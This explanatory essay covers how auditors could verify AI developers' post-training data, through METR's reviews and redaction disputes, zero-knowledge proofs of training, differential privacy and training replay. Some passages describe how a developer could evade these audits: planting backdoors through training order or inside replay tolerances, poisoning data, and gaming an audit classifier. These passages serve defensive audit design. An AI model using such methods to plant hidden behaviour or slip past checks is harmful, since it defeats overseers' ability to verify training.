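Rubrics are particularly informative because they show why one answer was preferred, which a bare label such as "B is better" doesn't. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, which a language model uses to grade answers during training. Lambert classes rubrics as prompt-specific AI feedback. For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might award three points for warning about raised blood pressure, two for mentioning drug interactions and two for suggesting a pharmacist. Answer B would score seven and answer A would score zero. An auditor would also notice that this rubric doesn't deduct points for length,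 so a three-page answer covering every side effect would score seven as well.

Auditors can check whether a developer's training recipe is consistent with its logs. Suppose the recipe lists 200,000 preference pairs, used once in batches of 64. Training should take 3,125 steps. If the log shows 3,900, the model processed 249,600 pairs, and the developer has to explain the extra 49,600. It may have used some pairs twice, or it may have added a dataset that the recipe leaves out. This check depends on the log being genuine, which proofs of training are meant to verify.

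Published specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, are the easiest training documents to obtain and the furthest from the data. Suppose a specification asks a model to be careful about medical risks without being needlessly cautious. Someone must turn this into instructions for annotators, perhaps "prefer the answer that mentions a relevant interaction". An annotator must then decide whether an interaction with blood pressure tablets is relevant, often in a hurry and without medical training. The intention can change at each step. A developer may also revise its specification but keep using labels from two years earlier.

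The gap can also be deliberate. For InstructGPT, OpenAI gave labellers different priorities for the training data and the final evaluation, so an auditor who had only the evaluation guidelines would have misjudged the labels that trained the reward model.

When a language model supplies the labels, an auditor can partly check whether they follow from the written principles. The auditor has the same model relabel 1,000 pairs using the same principles, then compares the new labels with the stored ones. Some will differ because the model's answers vary between runs. If many more differ than would between two fresh runs, the developer probably used other principles or another model, or edited the labels afterwards. There is no equivalent test for human annotators, because a person can't repeat the labeling from the same starting point.

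Documents can also show that a developer's argument is weak. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An auditor could find the same faults in a developer's survey of whether annotators understood their guidelines.

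Internal documents may also be more candid than public ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to two. A public training-data summary could simplify in a similar way, mentioning only "human trainers" even if internal papers show that staff doubted half the vendors' labels.

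### Who decides what auditors may publish

An auditor's private report matters to the public only if the auditor can describe it. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Partly for this reason, METR insisted that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude.

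Later agreements gave METR more freedom, and how much the developer cut depended on the material. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the report with and without redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but redacted nothing.

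METR's deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published 16 days later. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

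In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's own report did not include this second judgement, and readers without the evidence cannot check it. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more serious that readers cannot see it.

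A developer can influence a report without redacting anything. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It also says that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. The redaction statement at the top of such a report would not disclose these influences.

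The disagreement became public in October 2026, when Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

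The companies fear that evaluators who work inside one company could carry its secrets to another. This fear is reasonable, because the same few organisations evaluate several competitors. The talks covered having company staff observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. As a precaution, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename.

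The case against company control is that the facts companies want to keep secret are often the same ones that reveal risks. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Experts also worry that companies choose their own evaluators and, without agreed standards or legislation, could dictate how the examination works.

Both companies disputed parts of this picture, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps a right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wants only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. The sources said that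 both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but one source thought that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

In preference data, the details that reveal risks are nearly the same ones that developers want to keep secret. Reporting that a developer's labels reward flattery would expose a safety problem, but it would also show rivals what the developer paid annotators to prefer. Auditors could reduce this conflict by reporting whether the data meets limits agreed in advance. "Less than 1.5% of the records contain health information" gives a regulator what it needs and reveals less to a competitor than "1.1%, almost all from the chat product". This works only for questions that somebody thought to ask beforehand, so an unexpected finding would still lead to a dispute over what to disclose.

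### Proposals for independent audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where auditors can only query the model, from white-box access to its weights and internal workings, and from "outside-the-box" access to training data, methods, documentation and the developer's own evaluations. An auditor of post-training data mainly needs outside-the-box access, because even complete access to the weights doesn't reveal who labelled the ibuprofen pair or under which instructions.

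*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, instead grades audits by how much assurance they provide. Its four levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. Most of the inspections described above would fall well short of the top level, because the auditor relies on the developer to supply the right files.

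The companies now offer evaluators more access than before. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access", which is meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. It lists training information among the things Anthropic cannot publish, so evaluators may be the only outsiders who see how the company makes its preference data. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a September letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies.

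Giving auditors access does not settle who should pay them. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they assess, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Access also does not guarantee that auditors are competent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and evaluators' independence, and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

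Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to the emphasis on verification. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so investigators should focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgements and tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. Her objection has less force for datasets, because a claim such as "no record contains a telephone number on this list" is precise enough to check. It still applies to vague claims about training, such as "we train our models to be honest".

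Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff rule out complete openness. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. An auditor of preference data could disclose more without exposing any records. It could publish the instructions given to its classifier, the classifier's measured error rates, the rule for drawing the sample and the root of the dataset's Merkle tree. A second auditor given access under the same confidentiality terms could then repeat the work on the same data.

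## How can a developer prove a fact about data it does not show?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a fact about its data without outsiders reading it, whereas after a confidential inspection the public has to rely on what a few inspectors are allowed to publish. The developer publishes a commitment to its dataset and later a small file that proves a statement about the committed records, such as "at least 3% of them carry a safety label". Anyone can check the file. Counting labels already in the records is relatively easy to prove, but a proof takes much more computation when a neural network has to process every record. Proofs also can't show that the developer's labels are correct.

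### Convincing someone without showing them

The developer is the prover, and the auditor is the verifier who checks the developer's claim. A standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind verifier. The prover wants to convince her that the balls differ in colour. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees two colours always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and he would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers the verifier is convinced, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

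*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that proofs need for auditing AI models. Completeness means that the auditor always accepts an honest proof of a true statement. Soundness means that a developer has practically no chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing except that the statement is true.

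### Turning a count into equations

Suppose a developer has published the root of a Merkle tree over a million preference records, each with a label field set to 1 for safety records and 0 for all others. The developer wants to prove that at least 30,000 of the records are safety records, which would meet the 3% share recommended by China's annotation standard.

It first writes the calculation into a grid of numbers. In the system that Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe, a rule can require two cells to be equal, the cells in a row to satisfy an equation, or a value to appear in a fixed table. These are enough to express the count:

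| Record | Label | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 31,402 | 31,402 |

1. In every row, label × (label − 1) = 0. Only 0 and 1 satisfy this.
2. In every row, new total = old total + label.
3. Each old total equals the new total in the row above, and the first old total is 0.
4. The final total minus 30,000 gives a surplus, which must appear in a table of the numbers from 0 to 1,048,575.
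5. Each label belongs to a record whose hash leads to the published root.

A developer could cheat if any of these rules were left out. Without the first, it could write 30,000 in a single row. The fourth is needed because the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime number, so there are no negative numbers. A shortfall of one record would look like an enormous surplus, but that number isn't in the table.

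The fifth rule usually takes the most work, because the proof has to repeat the hashing. The developer can reduce this work by hashing each text beforehand and building the tree from the label, the text's hash and a random number, so that the proof handles short values instead of whole conversations. Hash functions such as Poseidon also suit these grids much better than SHA-256, so a developer that expects to prove things about its data should choose its commitment accordingly.

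An auditor who received the grid could check every row, but would also see every label. The developer therefore turns each column into a polynomial, a formula built from powers of x, that takes the column's values at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Take a dataset of only two records, labelled 0 and 1. The polynomial B(x) = x − 1 gives these labels at x = 1 and x = 2. Under the first rule, B(x) × (B(x) − 1) must be zero at both points, which happens exactly when it is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2). The developer must therefore supply another polynomial, Q, for which

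B(x) × (B(x) − 1) = (x − 1)(x − 2) × Q(x)

Here, Q is 1. The auditor tests the equation at a random point, say x = 10, and gets 9 × 8 = 72 on both sides. If the developer had written 2 as the second label, B(x) would be 2x − 2, and no polynomial Q would make the two sides equal everywhere. If the developer tried Q = 4, the left side at x = 10 would be 18 × 17 = 306 and the right side would be 288.

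This test becomes very reliable on a full-size dataset, even though the auditor checks only one point. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can agree at no more than d points. For a million rows, d is about two million, and the auditor can choose from more than 10^76 points, so the chance of missing a false label is less than one in 10^70.

The developer has to fix B and Q before it knows the point. It does this with a polynomial commitment, which also lets it reveal the value at one point and prove that the value is right. Random filler rows keep this value from revealing anything about the labels. The developer can calculate the point by hashing its own commitments, so it doesn't need a live auditor. That shortcut was dangerous for random samples, because a developer could try about 600 roots until a bad dataset passed, but here even 600 billion attempts would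 be useless.

The auditor learns that the dataset used to compute the root contains at least 30,000 records labelled as safety records, but not the exact number (31,402) or which records they are.

### ZKAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit to connect such facts to a trained neural network. One intended user is a copyright holder who wants to know whether a developer trained on their work. The researchers considered three existing options. The developer could release its data, weights and random seed so that others could repeat the training, but that would disclose everything. The two sides could hire a trusted third party, if they could agree on one. Or they could use multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's data, but versions that withstand cheating send a great deal of data. The researchers estimated up to five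 petabytes for an eight-layer image network, costing $450,000 in network fees.

ZKAudit has two stages. The first proves the training:

1. The developer commits to every training record and publishes the commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training will use the records.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public pre-trained model. For each step, it proves that it calculated the model's error and updated the weights correctly.
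4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The random order matters because a developer that chose the order itself could plant hidden behaviour without changing a single record.

In the second stage, an auditor sends a function F, which can be any calculation on the data and the weights. The developer runs F and publishes the answer, with a proof that it ran F on the committed data and weights. F might count safety labels or look for a copyrighted picture. It could also print the dataset, but the developer would presumably refuse to run that.

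Besides establishing a count, the stages together show that the records F examined produced the weights, and that the developer used no other records after starting from the public model. A customer would still need evidence that the chatbot they are using runs those weights.

Neural networks train with decimals, but the grid holds only whole numbers, so ZKAudit multiplies every value by a fixed scale factor and rounds the result. Always rounding down reduced accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With rounding to the nearest whole number and a large scale factor, models trained to recognise skin diseases, flowers and cars came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy achieved by ordinary training.

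| | Image classifier (MobileNet v2) | Film recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,020 to 15,557 images | 900,188 ratings |
| Time to prove one training step on one example | 48 to 328 seconds | 3 to 24 seconds |
| Time to check that proof | 10 milliseconds | 6 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 9 kB | 4.6 kB |

Each proof takes 10 milliseconds to check, so checking a training run with a million separately proved steps would take nearly three hours. An auditor could manage that easily, and the developer would do almost all of the computation.

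The paper's headline costs of about $10 and $108 cover only the second stage. Estimating a film's rank in the recommender's list to within one percentage point, to test whether the system was suppressing the film, cost $10.59. An estimate to within five points cost 42 cents. Checking whether any of the 1,020 flower photographs resembled a copyright holder's image cost $108, and summarizing the demographic make-up of a dataset that size would cost the same. Proofs of training started at $282 for a model within 1% of normal accuracy, and comparing two complete training runs of the recommender cost $8,456.

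The question that cost $108 is the most relevant to post-training data, because it required running a neural network on every item. The cost was about 10 cents per photograph, so a million photographs would cost over $100,000. A classifier that can recognise health information or bad advice in a conversation may well be larger than the image model.

ZKAudit has two acknowledged limits. It reveals the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which many developers keep secret, and it doesn't protect against poisoned data. If someone plants 250 records that teach a model a hidden behaviour, ZKAudit will still correctly prove that the developer trained on them. The auditor also needs separate evidence that the committed records are genuine and that the developer converted them properly into the model's input format.

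### What has followed

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives ZKAudit as an example of using proofs for audits, but describes training as substantially harder to prove than a model's individual answers. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues left language models to future work, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) have since addressed them.

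*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) adopts a list of five properties desirable in proofs for official use. ZKAudit's main version lacks two of them, resistance to quantum computers and a transparent setup, meaning one that relies on no secret. Its commitments depend on public numbers generated from a secret, and anyone who knew the secret could forge proofs. More than 75 participants generated these numbers jointly, and the result is safe if at least one of them was honest. ZKAudit can do without this step, but the proofs are then larger.

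On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posing no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, a British official confirmed a discovery but declined to identify the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), so these statements don't show whether any proof system is affected. A developer that wants a certificate to last for years should record which cryptography it used and keep the data in case it has to issue a new proof.

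### Measuring a share with two servers

There are other ways to count hidden records besides zero-knowledge proofs. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) studies how a developer could show a regulator or customer what share of its records has some attribute, such as describing women. The paper calls this distributional property attestation and compares an exact method with one that takes less computation.

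In the exact method, the developer splits every number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers run by different companies. If the servers calculate with remainders after division by 100, a label of 1 could become 37 and 64, because they add up to 101, which leaves a remainder of 1. Each server adds up its own shares without seeing any label, and combining the two sums gives the total.

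The servers exchanged only about 0.01 GB to compute the count. But to show that the model came from the same data, they also had to train it together. For networks with only three small layers, this took between 18 and 35 minutes and required exchanging between 229 and 1,438 GB. The method gives no wrong answers as long as the servers follow the procedure and don't pool their shares.

In the method that needs less computation, the auditor receives the model's weights and tries to infer the share from them. It trains many models on data with known shares, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from a model's first layer. The researchers set the classifier to wrongly accept 5% of models. It recognised every model trained on census data with no women or only women, but only 12% of the models when about 40% of the records described women. In a similar test for race, where about 70% of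 the records described white people, it recognised 5%, which is no better than guessing.

A developer can also cheat by slightly altering the first layer. Training the classifier on altered models stopped most of these attempts, but in the worst cases about 35% still passed. The researchers therefore propose a hybrid scheme in which the auditor starts with the test that needs less computation, and a developer that fails can ask for the exact calculation. This first test would be little help in checking a 3% rule, because on the census data it worked in steps of 10 percentage points.

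### Finding someone else's records

A zero-knowledge proof leaves a file that anyone can verify later, but a regulator who arrives months after two servers finish a calculation cannot check it. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sharma (2026) gives this as a reason for preferring zero-knowledge proofs.

The thesis deals with a bank that suspects a financial company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. To prove this by ordinary means, the bank would have to show the records to an outsider, which may itself break EU data protection law. Sharma's protocol avoids the disclosure:

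1. Before the training, the bank publishes the root of a tree built over its records.
2. The company publishes a commitment to each of its training records. After training, it proves that it calculated every step correctly on the committed data.
3. For each of the company's commitments, the bank proves either that its own tree contains the same record or that it doesn't.
4. The auditor checks all the proofs. It learns which of the company's records match the bank's, but sees none of them.

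Sharma tested this on credit-card records, with 4,096 records on each side and overlaps from 5% to 100%. The auditor identified every match, with no false matches. The tests included no forged proofs, so they show only that the protocol works when everyone follows it.

In the largest timed configuration, with 256 records of 23 features each, the company took about 3 seconds to prove a training step and the auditor took about half a second to check it. Sharma estimates that proving 100 steps on 30,000 records would take about 10 hours. Ten hours is tolerable for a lawsuit, but the models are linear and logistic regressions, which have roughly one weight per feature.

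The protocol also has a serious gap. The company commits to its table of data twice, by columns for the proof of training and by rows for the comparison with the bank. The protocol does not yet ensure that the two commitments describe the same table, so a company could train on the stolen records and submit clean ones for the comparison, which is the fraud the bank wants to expose. Sharma outlines a repair, in which the company must show that both commitments agree at a randomly chosen cell, and calls it the highest priority for future work.

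Even with that fix, the comparison would find only exact copies, so it suits account numbers and database entries better than conversations, which a developer can paraphrase with a language model.

Hiding the records also makes them harder to match. The company's row commitments don't include a secret random number, so outsiders can guess predictable records. Sharma suggests adding such a number, but then two commitments to the same record would differ, and the bank could no longer find matches by looking up commitments.

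### Who vouches for the labels

The proof about safety labels doesn't show that the labels are correct, and cryptography alone can't fix this. A developer could write 1 in the label field of 30,000 cookery questions and still produce a valid proof. Research on proofs of training usually doesn't address this problem. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed dataset is authenticated, so that the developer cannot invent or alter it, and notes that earlier work makes the same assumption.

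Digital signatures can supply some of that authentication. The company that labels the data signs each record with a private key, and publishes another key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Each signature covers the record, its label and the version of the guidelines the annotators followed. The developer's proof then also shows that every label it counts has a valid signature. This way, the developer can't change a label unnoticed, and it doesn't have to reveal the text.

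The developer could still raise the share of safety records by leaving out some of the others. To prevent this, the vendor should also sign the root and size of each complete batch, and the proof should cover whole batches. These signatures don't help if the vendor labels carelessly or signs whatever its customer wants. The auditor has to decide whether to trust the vendor, which is hard if the developer hides the vendor's name.

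Another approach is to ignore the developer's labels and run a classifier inside the proof. Both sides agree on the classifier and fix its weights with a commitment. The proof shows how many records the classifier flagged, including those it flagged by mistake. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 3.67% of a dataset in which exactly 3% of the records are real safety records, so the developer should have to prove at least 36,700 flags in a million records. A dataset with only 30,000 flags would contain about 22,500 real safety records.

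A developer that knows the classifier in advance can fill its dataset with records that trigger it, such as ordinary questions with a few alarming words added. Luck and colleagues demonstrated a related attack on proofs about a model's accuracy. Knowing the auditor's test data, they designed training data so that a model honestly trained on it scored over 99% in the audit but less than 30% on new examples of the same kind. They judged six of the nine published systems they examined to be at least partly vulnerable.

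Their remedy is to use test data that is independent of the model and its training data. By the same reasoning, an auditor should reveal the classifier only after the developer has published the root. The auditor would then need a different classifier for the developer's next dataset.

It may be easier to keep the developer's labels and read a few of the records behind them. The auditor can use the running totals in the grid to choose these records at random. After the developer has committed to the grid, the auditor draws 400 random numbers between 1 and 30,000. For the number 17,204, the developer opens the record at which the total rises from 17,203 to 17,204 and proves that it is the right one. If all 400 are real safety records, then by the rule of three, the share of false labels among those 30,000 is below 0.75%, with 95% confidence. Reading 400 records from the whole dataset would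 be much less informative, because only about 12 of them would be safety records. The developer gives up some secrecy, because the auditor sees 400 conversations in full.

### When the answers identify a record

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the answer, but several answers together can expose a single record even when every proof works correctly. Suppose an auditor asks how many of a million records contain health information, and the developer proves that the number is 11,240. The auditor then asks how many of those don't mention a particular street address, and the developer proves that the number is 11,239. The auditor now knows that exactly one record contains health information and mentions that address, and may know who lives there.

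Refusing the second question isn't a reliable defence, because two auditors could each ask one harmless-looking question and compare answers. Replacing exact counts with yes-or-no answers only slows the process down. An auditor who chooses the thresholds well can find an exact count between zero and a million with 20 questions of the form "is it at least this many?"

The standard protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. For a count, the noise often comes from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a given amount of noise is proportional to

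exp(−ε × |noise|)

A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the published count is within 30 of the truth 95% of the time. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. The two answers above might come out as 11,228 and 11,251, and the auditor would learn almost nothing from the difference about the person at that address. An error of 30 hardly matters to a regulator who wants to know whether a dataset contains 30,000 safety records.

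The protection weakens with every question. If the developer draws new noise each time, an auditor who asks the same question 400 times can average the answers and usually get within one or two of the true count. In the worst case, the values of ε add up, so 50 questions at 0.1 each give a total of 5, which raises the factor from 1.11 to 148. All the auditors of a dataset therefore have to share one limit on questions, and someone has to track how many they have asked.

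Noise also lets the developer cheat by picking noise that lifts its count over the threshold. If the auditor supplied the noise, it could subtract it to recover the exact count. The two can instead generate the noise together. The developer commits to a secret number, the auditor then sends a random one, and a hash of the two determines the noise. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the developer added the right amount without revealing the noise.

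Noise makes it impossible to answer some of the most important questions. If an auditor asks whether any record contains a particular telephone number, the true count may be zero or one, and an error of 30 would make the two indistinguishable. The copyright search in ZKAudit has the same difficulty, because it checks whether one item is in the data. Such questions need exact answers, so privacy depends on limiting who may ask them. A developer could, for example, answer a question about a telephone number only for someone who can show that the number is theirs.

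## How can a developer prove that its model was trained on the declared data?

A proof that a dataset contains 30,000 safety records is of little use if the developer trained its model on other data. ZKAudit ruled this out for a small image classifier and a film recommender by proving every training step. Language models are far larger, and the methods of linking one to its data that require less computation either reveal a great deal to the auditor or prove less than they seem to.

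### Replaying a recorded run

The simplest evidence is a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights) that the developer saves at regular intervals during training, as most developers already do. The developer later gives these to the auditor, along with the data, code, settings and the order in which the records were used. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the earlier one on the records listed for that stretch, and compares the result with the later one. Re-running all of the training would be more thorough, but according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

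The two results rarely match exactly, because processors keep a limited number of digits and the order of additions therefore affects the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train these models, split long sums into parts and add them in an order that can vary from run to run. The differences build up over thousands of steps, so the auditor needs a tolerance:

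error = distance between the two results / average distance the weights travelled during the stretch

If training moves the weights 10 units and the results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. A developer can hide small changes to the weights within the tolerance, and the researchers acknowledge that such changes may be enough to plant a backdoor.

A developer can remove this slack by forcing its chips to add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, found that training a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) this way took between 1.6% and 8.2% longer, with the largest increase for the longest texts. A replay on the same type of chip should then match to the last digit. An auditor using another type of chip would still get different digits, because chip types differ in how they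 order and round sums.

Replaying every stretch takes too much computation, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* adds a test that needs less. A language model briefly does better on text it has just seen. The auditor compares the model's loss on a declared record with its average loss on held-out text, and the gap should jump at the checkpoint right after that record. In experiments with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), testing 1% of the records was enough to expose invented checkpoints. At that rate, the new checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker late in training, when each adjustment to the weights is small. Developers usually make small adjustments in post-training too, so the test may work less well there.

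The auditor can't use this test to find undeclared data, because it doesn't know which records to try. When the researchers added 5% undeclared program code to one stretch of training, the test did not detect it. But the weights had changed unusually far, and replaying the stretch exposed the addition. A developer could mask this large change by skipping some declared records, although the test can detect the omission.

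A dishonest developer might also search for a second, innocuous dataset that would account for the same weights. To prevent this, the protocol derives the training order from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single letter reshuffles all the records, so the innocuous dataset would have an order that doesn't match the checkpoints. The method also works when data arrives in several large batches, each with its own order, so it would suit a developer that collects preferences in rounds.

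Replay exposes far more data than random sampling does. If a developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and used 64 preference pairs in each step, replaying the training between two consecutive checkpoints would show the auditor 64,000 pairs in full. The researchers suggest replaying on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and giving the auditor only hashes outside that cluster.

### Proving each step of a fine-tuning run

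A zero-knowledge proof of training gives the auditor a file to check instead of data to train on. Liao, Wang and colleagues, in *VeriLoRA*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2026, proved training steps for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a large table of weights W and trains two thin tables, B and A:

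adapted table = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin tables of width 8 contain 65,536 in total. Liao and colleagues applied LoRA to only one type of table in each layer of the model.

One proved step covers three calculations on a single example:

1. In the forward pass, the model reads the example and calculates its loss.
2. In the backward pass, the training program works out how a small change to each trained weight would affect the loss.
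3. In the update, the program adjusts A and B to reduce the loss.

Most of this work consists of multiplying matrices, which the proof checks at random points. Exponentials don't fit that method, so the proof looks them up in a fixed table. A single table for every possible input would be enormous, so the researchers use the fact that e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b to split each input into five parts and look those up in tables of 65,536 entries.

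| On one A100 GPU | Llama 3.2 3B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one step | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Checking one step | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Proving 10,000 steps (calculated) | 14 days | 29 days |
| Checking 10,000 steps (calculated) | 5 hours | 10 hours |

Ordinary training took 0.89 seconds per step for the smaller model, so proving a step takes about 137 times as long. The paper gives the slowdown as about three orders of magnitude, which is more than its timings imply. Preparing the commitments took another 156 seconds for the smaller model and 554 for the larger one.

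Because each step used one example, 10,000 steps cover only 10,000 examples. For the larger model, one GPU would take nearly eight years to generate the proofs for a million instruction examples, about as many as Tülu 3 used. The developer could probably split the work among many GPUs, since it knows all the intermediate weights once training has finished. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, the proofs would cost about $140,000, which a large developer could afford. The auditor would need 43 days to check the proofs one after another, unless the developer first combined them into a single proof, which VeriLoRA doesn't do.

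VeriLoRA hides the training examples, but its protocol has no step showing that they belong to a dataset the developer committed to earlier. A Merkle path for each example could show this. Like ZKAudit, VeriLoRA also replaces the GPUs' decimals with scaled whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such proofs describe a different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. A developer could answer this objection by releasing the weights that the whole-number calculation produced, provided that the model still performed well.

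### Limiting how often the model sees sensitive records

Counting the medical records in a dataset doesn't show how much the model learned from them, because a developer can use some records more often than others. Suppose 3% of a million records are medical. If the developer uses each medical record five times and every other record once, 13% of the records processed during training are medical.

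*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes a quota on use. Each committed record carries tags for its source, its licence and its subject area. As the developer proves each training step, the proof also adds up the tags of the records in that batch. For a pass of 200,000 examples with a 5% cap on medical items, it would have to show that

medical items in batch 1 + medical items in batch 2 + … ≤ 10,000

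The auditor learns that the total stayed within the limit, but not which records the developer used. If the choice of records isn't sensitive, the developer can instead publish the random seed (a number that determines all the random choices), and the auditor can work out every batch itself. A chain of hashes connects the weights before and after each step, so the developer can't insert an unproved step.

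This design is useful for any rule about a share of the training data, but it is still vulnerable to false labels. A developer that labels a patient's question "general" can use that question any number of times.

The experiments are much less convincing. The paper reports no quota violations and 16.8 seconds of proving time per step, but it names neither the language model nor the proof software. Its figures are also inconsistent, since 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take 3,125 steps per pass, but the paper describes passes of 10,000 steps. The 5% medical cap comes from a simulated case. Until someone repeats the work with a named model, VeriLoRA's timings are a better guide to proving time.

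### Avoiding the steps altogether

For some simple models, a developer can prove that the final model is correct without proving each step of the training. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) does this for convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl. The proof shows that the trained model lies close to the bottom.

A model with one weight, w, illustrates why this can work. Its task is to come as close as possible to the numbers 2, 3 and 7, and its loss is the sum of the squared distances. The slope of this loss is 6w − 24, which is zero at w = 4. If a developer presents w = 4.1, where the slope is 0.6, the best value must be 0.6 / 6 = 0.1 away, because the slope changes by 6 for each unit of w. The auditor doesn't need to know how many steps training took. The size of the statement to prove in the researchers' method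 doesn't depend on the number of steps either.

Language models don't have a loss of this shape. Different runs on the same data can produce different weights, and there is no single correct set of weights to measure the distance from. The method therefore can't replace step-by-step proofs for post-training.

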